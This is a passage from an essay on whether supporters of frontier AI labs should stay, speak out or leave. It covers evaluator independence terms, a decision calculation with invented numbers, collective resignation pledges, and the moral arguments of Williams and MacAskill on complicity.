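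Access Now explained that it hadn't seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also thought civil society's role in the organization was shrinking. It preferred to spend its time where it expected to have more effect, at a time when governments were becoming more willing to ban technologies such as facial recognition.

Access Now's resignation received some press coverage, but no member company is known to have changed a policy because of it, and the Partnership carried on. The companies could manage without Access Now because they had other civil society groups to talk to. They also hadn't made Access Now any specific promise that it could accuse them of breaking. Leaving did free up Access Now's time and end its association with the Partnership, and other groups could weigh its reasons when deciding whether to join. An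 ally may reasonably leave for those benefits alone, but it has little reason to expect that leaving will change how the companies behave.

### Terms that protect an ally's independence

An ally has the best chance of getting good terms before the lab announces the partnership, because afterward the lab already has some of the credibility it wanted. The most important term is the right to publish. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the resulting post, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of it. Under the October agreement with Anthropic, METR can publish without approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, and METR can say whether it thinks each removal was justified. An evaluator that can't get such terms should at least insist on the right to disclose the terms it accepted.

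Outside allies should get their money from somewhere other than the lab. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. At OpenAI, it used about $400,000 worth of free model use in six days. Few nonprofits could easily afford that, though it isn't income. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. That rule doesn't cover an evaluator whose donors own the shares, so allies should also disclose their donors' large holdings in the lab.

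Personal ties can also raise doubts about an evaluator's independence. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) points out that METR began as part of an organization led by Christiano, who once shared a house with Amodei. The conservative outlet treats this as proof that METR isn't independent, though METR's criticism of Anthropic in October is evidence against that. Readers can judge such ties properly only if evaluators disclose them. OpenAI's program has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

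Finally, an ally should state in advance what would make it stop cooperating. An evaluator might say it will leave if the lab vetoes an important finding, refuses to share data that a safety claim depends on, or publicly misrepresents the evaluator's work. A career adviser might say it will stop listing the lab's safety jobs if the lab moves people hired for them to other work. Stating these conditions makes a threat to leave more credible, because an ally that ignored them would damage its own reputation. It also helps outsiders understand a departure, because the ally can name the condition that led to it.

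## How can a supporter compare staying, speaking out and leaving?

Before setting conditions for leaving, an evaluator or employee has to work out when leaving would do more good than staying. They need to weigh what they might change from inside against the harm they might do there and what they could achieve elsewhere. Nobody can measure these factors precisely, but a supporter can use a simple calculation to see which matter most to the decision.

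### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a safety researcher wants their lab to adopt one safety measure, such as outside testing of every model before release. All the values in the table are invented. Both p and q are increases in the chance that the lab adopts the measure, compared with the researcher leaving quietly.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Value of the safety measure | 100 |
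| p | Added chance of winning it by staying | 3% |
| g | Legitimacy cost of staying | 1 |
| k | Harm added by the researcher's work, after allowing for what a replacement would do | 0.5 |
| q | Added chance of winning it by resigning publicly | 0.5% |
| o | Value of the next-best work | 1.2 |

Staying is worth pB − g − k = 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and leaving is worth qB + o = 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, so the researcher should leave, by a narrow margin. The two options are equal at p = 3.2%. If the researcher raised their estimate of p to 3.4%, staying would be worth 1.9 and would be the better choice.

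Nobody knows their own influence that precisely. If the researcher thinks p is somewhere between 1% and 5%, staying could be worth from −0.5 to 3.5, and the comparison can't show whether to stay. It is more useful to people whose estimates are far from the dividing line. With p at 10%, staying would be worth 8.5, and a few mistakes in the other numbers wouldn't change the answer.

Staying is better when p − q is greater than (g + k + o)/B, which is 2.7 percentage points here. So the researcher needs more influence inside the lab than they would have by resigning, and the difference must be large enough to make up for the drawbacks of staying and the work they would give up.

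Some people feel they have to stay because the stakes are so high, but higher stakes usually strengthen the case for leaving too. Someone who thinks AI is twice as dangerous should usually double g, k and o as well as B, because false reassurance and reckless work would do more harm, and useful work elsewhere would do more good. That gives 3 for staying and 3.4 for leaving, so the researcher should still leave. If B alone doubled, staying would win by 4.5 to 2.2.

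The sum leaves out pay, shares and family. These can be good reasons to stay, but it is better to consider them separately. Otherwise a person who wants to stay for the money may persuade themselves that p is higher than it is.

The best evidence about p comes from past attempts to change something. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent early 2026 trying to stop Google from giving the Pentagon its AI without firm limits. He organized the petition to Jeff Dean, which gathered about 250 signatures, and sent a 25-page proposal for limits and oversight to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner says they never gave him an assessment of it. Google then signed a deal without firm limits, although senior managers had assured him it wouldn't. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he asks when safety-minded staff would ever win a binding term if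 they couldn't win one then.

His experience suggests that p was low at Google for that demand. But an employee who raised the chance of success by three percentage points would still usually fail, so one defeat can't show that p was zero. Turner also had some effect. He persuaded Dean to sign the legal brief supporting Anthropic, and The New York Times, which he quotes, reported that the Google signatures made some Pentagon officials warier of relying on the company.

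### Speaking out while staying

An employee who criticizes the lab in public may lower g, because outsiders will no longer mistake their presence for approval. Suppose the researcher's criticism cuts g from 1 to 0.4. If it also annoys colleagues and reduces p to 2.5%, staying and speaking out is worth 1.6, slightly more than staying silent and slightly less than leaving. If p falls to 2%, speaking out is worth only 1.1. If the criticism instead gives sympathetic managers more influence and raises p to 3.5%, speaking out is worth 2.6 and becomes the best option.

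The effect on colleagues can therefore matter as much as the effect on the public, and it probably depends on how many other people are speaking out. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Julie Steele at OpenAI said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Some staff at the labs also urged top executives to pause development. An employee who joins several colleagues in speaking out is less likely to look like a troublemaker than one who speaks first.

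Dismissal is the other risk. A dismissed researcher loses control of the timing and may lose shares or a visa. The lab may also frighten their colleagues into silence, which reduces p for everyone else. The sum understates these harms. Dismissal looks almost harmless there because a dismissed researcher can do the same outside work as one who resigned, and the dismissal may attract more attention. A researcher who expects to speak out should therefore work out beforehand what they would do if dismissed.

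### Different roles, different sums

In its review of careers at leading AI labs, 80,000 Hours says that the effect of working there is hard to assess and varies by role, and that people should probably avoid some roles. The same is true of other ways of supporting a lab.

For an engineer who makes models more powerful, k is usually the most important number. The harder it would be for the lab to find someone as good, the larger k is. The engineer may have more influence than they expect, since they see work that safety staff may not, and managers can't dismiss their worries as part of a safety researcher's job. But if they never object to anything, p is zero, and staying does no good unless their replacement would do more harm. Moving to safety work at the same lab is also an option.

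A safety lead has a higher p than most employees because they attend the meetings where managers make decisions. If the likely replacement would be less careful, k is negative and counts in favor of staying. But g and q are also high, because outsiders know who the lead is and would notice their resignation. The decision depends mostly on whether managers still act on the lead's advice. A lead who repeatedly fails to get the computing power they request, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did, should lower their estimate of p, even if everyone is still polite to them.

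For a donor, staying means continuing to pay. The money may add a lot of harm at a young lab and almost none at one with billions in revenue, but p shrinks as the lab gets richer. A donor can estimate o more easily than an employee can, because money can pay for almost anything. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2013), points out that donors who learn something new can switch causes more easily than people who have built a career in one field. For a donor who has already paid in full, q depends on whether they explain themselves publicly.

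An evaluator's p is the chance that its findings will change a safeguard, a release or a law. Its g depends largely on whether it can publish what it finds. If it can, a critical report may correct a lab's undeserved reputation and even make g negative. If the lab would replace the evaluator with one that demands less access, k may be negative too.

### Waiting for better information

Leaving is hard to reverse. A former employee loses their access and any unvested shares, and the lab doesn't have to take them back. Someone who stays can still leave later, which is an added reason to stay if they are likely to learn something in the meantime.

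Suppose the lab has just appointed a new head of safety, and the researcher will know in six months whether this person can get things done. If so, p will be 5% and staying will be worth 3.5. If not, p will be 1% and staying will be worth −0.5. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average p is still 3%, and leaving now is still worth 1.7. But a researcher who waits, then stays after good news and leaves after bad news, gets 3.5 half the time and 1.7 the other half, for an average of 2.6.

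While waiting, the researcher keeps doing the lab's work and adding to its credibility, and the outside job may disappear. If these downsides lower the value of waiting by 0.5, to 2.1, waiting is still better than leaving at once.

That assumes the researcher would leave after bad news, but six months later they may have lowered their standards or found new reasons to stay. If the chance that they would leave is only 50%, waiting is worth 1.55, which is less than leaving now. With these numbers, waiting is better only if that chance is above about 64%. People who tell themselves they can always leave later should ask how likely they are to do it.

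Waiting can also weaken researchers' position. *AI safety has 12 months left* argues that AI is shifting productivity from labor to capital, and that labs will eventually care more about shareholders' capital than about keeping researchers happy. The deadline in the title is a guess, but labs are already automating some of their research. If researchers become easier to replace, both p and q will fall while they wait.

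The timing of the company's decision matters too. Turner realized in February that Google would probably sign, and thought about leaving then. He stayed and used his access to campaign, which he could hardly have done as effectively from outside. But because he left after the deal, his resignation couldn't prevent it. An employee whose departure would really hurt the company should make that clear before managers commit.

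### Writing down conditions for leaving

A person can try to stop their standards from slipping by writing down what would make them leave and showing it to someone outside the lab. *What if AI safety employees unionised* illustrates the weakness of doing this alone with an imaginary researcher who tells their boss in writing that they will quit if the company starts racing. A few months later, the company abandons its safety commitments. The researcher can threaten to quit, but one person's threat probably won't change the company's decision. If they promise to leave next time instead, nobody will take the second threat as seriously as the first.

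So the conditions may not give the researcher any leverage. They can still help the researcher notice that their own standards have changed, as long as they are specific and somebody asks about them.

In *When would you leave Anthropic*, Lovkush recalls suggesting to an Anthropic researcher at a party that lab staff should publish the conditions under which they would leave. The researcher, who worked on making models more capable, thought people would copy and paste a meaningless statement. Lovkush then proposed that staff talk privately with an outsider every six months about whether to stay. The researcher feared an inquisition but ran out of good objections, though Lovkush admits that this memory is shaky.

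Google's record supports the researcher's doubts about public statements. In 2018, Dean, Hassabis and thousands of others pledged not to participate in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks signatories at Google should now explain how staying is consistent with that pledge, say they no longer stand by it, or quit. He argues people will give less weight to their next promise if they do none of these.

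But the pledge didn't specify what signatories would do if their employer sold AI to an army for general use. Google's contract also includes a nonbinding statement that its AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. A signatory could argue that supplying AI on those terms doesn't amount to supporting such weapons. Supporters who set a condition for leaving need to settle questions like this in advance.

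In a passage Turner quotes from a book about DeepMind, Hassabis raises a more basic objection, that people who set firm limits years in advance will probably put them in the wrong places. He preferred to earn trust within Google and help decide safety questions as they came up. Turner thinks this is backwards, because an executive who relies on trust faces the same pressure as a formal oversight board, but out of public view and with shares and friendships at stake. Both have a point. Anthropic found the thresholds in its scaling policy harder to test than it had expected, but a person with no fixed limits can find a reason to accept almost anything.

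Conditions that expire after six months or a year would partly answer Hassabis's objection, since the employee could then revise them in light of new evidence. They should make revisions on the agreed date, not in the week when the lab does something they had said they wouldn't accept. For example, a safety researcher might write in January that they will resign by September if the lab releases its next major model without outside testing. They could also record their estimate of p and what they expect to achieve by September, so that they have to change the estimate if they fail.

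The outsider should own no shares in the lab and be willing to ask awkward questions. Confidentiality may prevent the employee from describing what has happened, so the two of them can choose conditions that depend on public events, or agree that the outsider will ask only whether any condition has been met.

There is no good evidence on whether lab employees keep to such conditions. MacAskill recommends a similar remedy for people who take high-paying jobs so they can donate and who fear their colleagues will change their values. They can announce their plans widely, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or even bind themselves legally to give. An employee can't as easily bind themselves to resign. Still, writing a page and talking to a friend twice a year takes very little effort, so it is worth doing even if it only sometimes works.

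### Acting together

One person's p and q depend on what everyone else does. Suppose a lab would adopt the safety measure only if it expected to lose 50 hard-to-replace people. If ten are ready to leave, an eleventh makes no difference, so that person's q is close to zero. If 49 are ready, the fiftieth can secure the measure, which is worth 100. The same person in the same job may therefore be right to stay in the first case and to join the others in the second.

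Everyone may wait for others to act, for two reasons. Some people would leave if enough others did, but don't know whether the others will. Other people would rather keep their jobs and let their colleagues make the sacrifice, since everybody benefits from a safer lab. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI companies' reluctance to slow down alone.

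Better information helps with the first problem. *We Will Not Be Divided*, the letter from Google and OpenAI employees, warned that the Pentagon's strategy would work only if "none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. But the signatories didn't promise to act if their companies gave in.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge in which each researcher would agree to stop working on more capable models for a set number of months if enough employees at every leading lab, including Chinese ones, agreed to do the same. They could take leave, walk out or do only safety work. A website would verify the signatories and publish running totals, but keep the names secret unless the totals reached the target. Nobody would have to go first. Researchers would also keep some leverage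 after a temporary stoppage, whereas resigning would use it up.

The proposal also lists obstacles. Verifying that someone works at a lab may always carry some risk that the employer will find out. Foreign employees on some US visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs, and researchers in China could face trouble from the government. Requiring every lab to take part protects signatories from handing the lead to a competitor, but it also lets researchers at a single lab prevent the stoppage by refusing to join. People who would rather let others make the sacrifice can also decline to sign.

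*What if AI safety employees unionised* suggests that employees at one lab jointly agree to resign if the company crosses certain lines. A third party would tell the employer how many people had signed, and might also judge whether the company had crossed a line. According to the post, a determined employer would look for loopholes. The post adds that the lines would be hard to choose, because few people will give up millions of dollars over a minor incident, but by the time something serious happens it may be too late for resignations to help.

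A company can break up such a group by paying its members to stay. Turner imagines Google offering senior employees $15 million each. If a few accepted, the rest would doubt that leaving could still work and would stay too. He therefore preferred to rely on very few people. He thought Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing Dean would be a disaster for its AI program. A small group is easier to hold together, but the plan fails if one person decides against it. Turner doesn't know what Dean said to Google's leaders in private, but he infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave.

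Funders could make a joint threat more credible by promising to support people who resign. *What if AI safety employees unionised* suggests that nonprofits could sponsor foreign researchers who quit. Nonprofit research organizations, unlike many other US nonprofits, are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B work visas, so they could hire at short notice. These organizations would need real work for the researchers and enough money to pay dozens of people at once.

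### Is some work wrong whatever its effects?

Some people reject this kind of comparison because they think it leaves out the most important question, whether the work itself is wrong. A friend of Lovkush told the Anthropic researcher at the party that people who work for leading labs are committing an evil act, though the friend didn't think they were evil people. On this view, an engineer who knowingly helps build something dangerous is complicit and shares responsibility for what the group does, even if the lab could replace them tomorrow. If 1,000 engineers are all replaceable, each can set k close to zero, even though together they build the whole system.

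Bernard Williams (1973) gives the best-known example of such a case in *Utilitarianism*. George is a chemist in poor health who can't find work and has small children to support. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research faster. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, would tell George to accept because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly.

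Williams thinks this is the wrong answer. He argues that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons may be part of what his life is about. The utilitarian asks him to set it aside because someone else is willing to do worse. That would let other people's plans determine his actions, which Williams calls an attack on George's integrity.

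George thinks of his objection as a judgment that the work is wrong. A utilitarian who replied that his distress belongs in the sum as a harm would miss Williams's point, because an objection counted as merely an unpleasant feeling will have little weight. For the same reason, a lab employee who shares George's view should rule out the job before doing the sum, rather than choose a larger value for k.

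Williams accepts that effects can matter. In his second example, a traveler named Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot 20 people. The captain offers to let the other 19 go if Jim kills one himself. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept, but finds this less obvious than a utilitarian would.

MacAskill defends people who take morally controversial jobs to do good. He accepts for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but he thinks many objections to a job depend on a mistake. For example, a climate campaigner might refuse to work for an oil company because she wants to limit climate change, but if she could limit it more by taking the job and donating her salary, her own deeper commitment would favor the job. MacAskill cites Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but used the income to support Karl Marx. He thinks Engels showed more integrity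 by taking the job than he would have by refusing it.

The disagreement partly depends on what a supporter is committed to. MacAskill's reply applies to supporters who want above all to reduce the danger from AI, if working at a lab really does reduce it, but not to those who are committed to not building dangerous AI themselves, as George was to opposing weapons research. A safety researcher or an evaluator, whose own work is meant to make the systems safer, can accept his argument more easily than an engineer who trains the models.

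MacAskill's argument also has limits for engineers. One of his conditions is that the person does no more harm than their replacement would, unless they do much more good in other ways. An unusually talented engineer may not meet this condition. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. But Schindler deliberately ran his factories badly, while an engineer who stays at a lab usually has to do the job well to keep it.

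MacAskill excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man, and defends only controversial ones, such as some jobs in oil or finance. People who disagree about working at AI labs may be disagreeing about which group those jobs belong in. An engineer who believes their company has a serious chance of killing everyone will find it hard to treat the job as an ordinary controversial career. They might instead compare themselves to Jim and argue that so much is at stake that they have to get involved. But the prisoners were begging Jim to accept, while most of the people AI might harm have never been asked.
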